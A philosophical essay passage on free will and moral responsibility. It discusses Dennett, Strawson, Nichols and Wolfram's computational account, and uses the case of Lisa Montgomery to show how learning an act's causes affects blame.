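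Dennett's account gives us a way to decide whom to excuse, but it does not fully answer Harris, since luck also plays a part in who acquires these abilities. Dennett accepts this and says partial responsibility is enough. Galen Strawson would answer that it is not enough for the deepest kind of desert. Their disagreement does not depend on ignorance of causes. Nichols thinks the belief in undetermined choice is unfounded, but he still defends moral anger and retribution because he thinks they do not depend on that belief.

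Wolfram does try to base responsibility on computation. In Wolfram Science's *Responsibility [and free will]*, he argues that if the processes in our brains are irreducible, it is reasonable to regard them as responsible for what we do, rather than the rules or circumstances behind them. Since these processes are part of us, it makes sense to hold us responsible. But if someone found a shortcut for predicting one thief's decisions, this reasoning would give that thief an excuse that other thieves lack, even though he stole for the same reasons and could have responded to the same warnings.

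Learning about the causes of an act can still change how much we blame someone. Hossenfelder describes Lisa Montgomery, whom the United States executed in 2021 for murdering a pregnant woman. Her lawyers said that her mother had abused her throughout childhood and that her stepfather and his friends had raped her from the age of thirteen. In prison, doctors diagnosed psychosis and a traumatic brain injury, among other conditions. These facts matter to blame because they raise doubts about how well she could control herself or respond to reasons. Every act has causes the agent cannot see, including the acts of people nobody would excuse.
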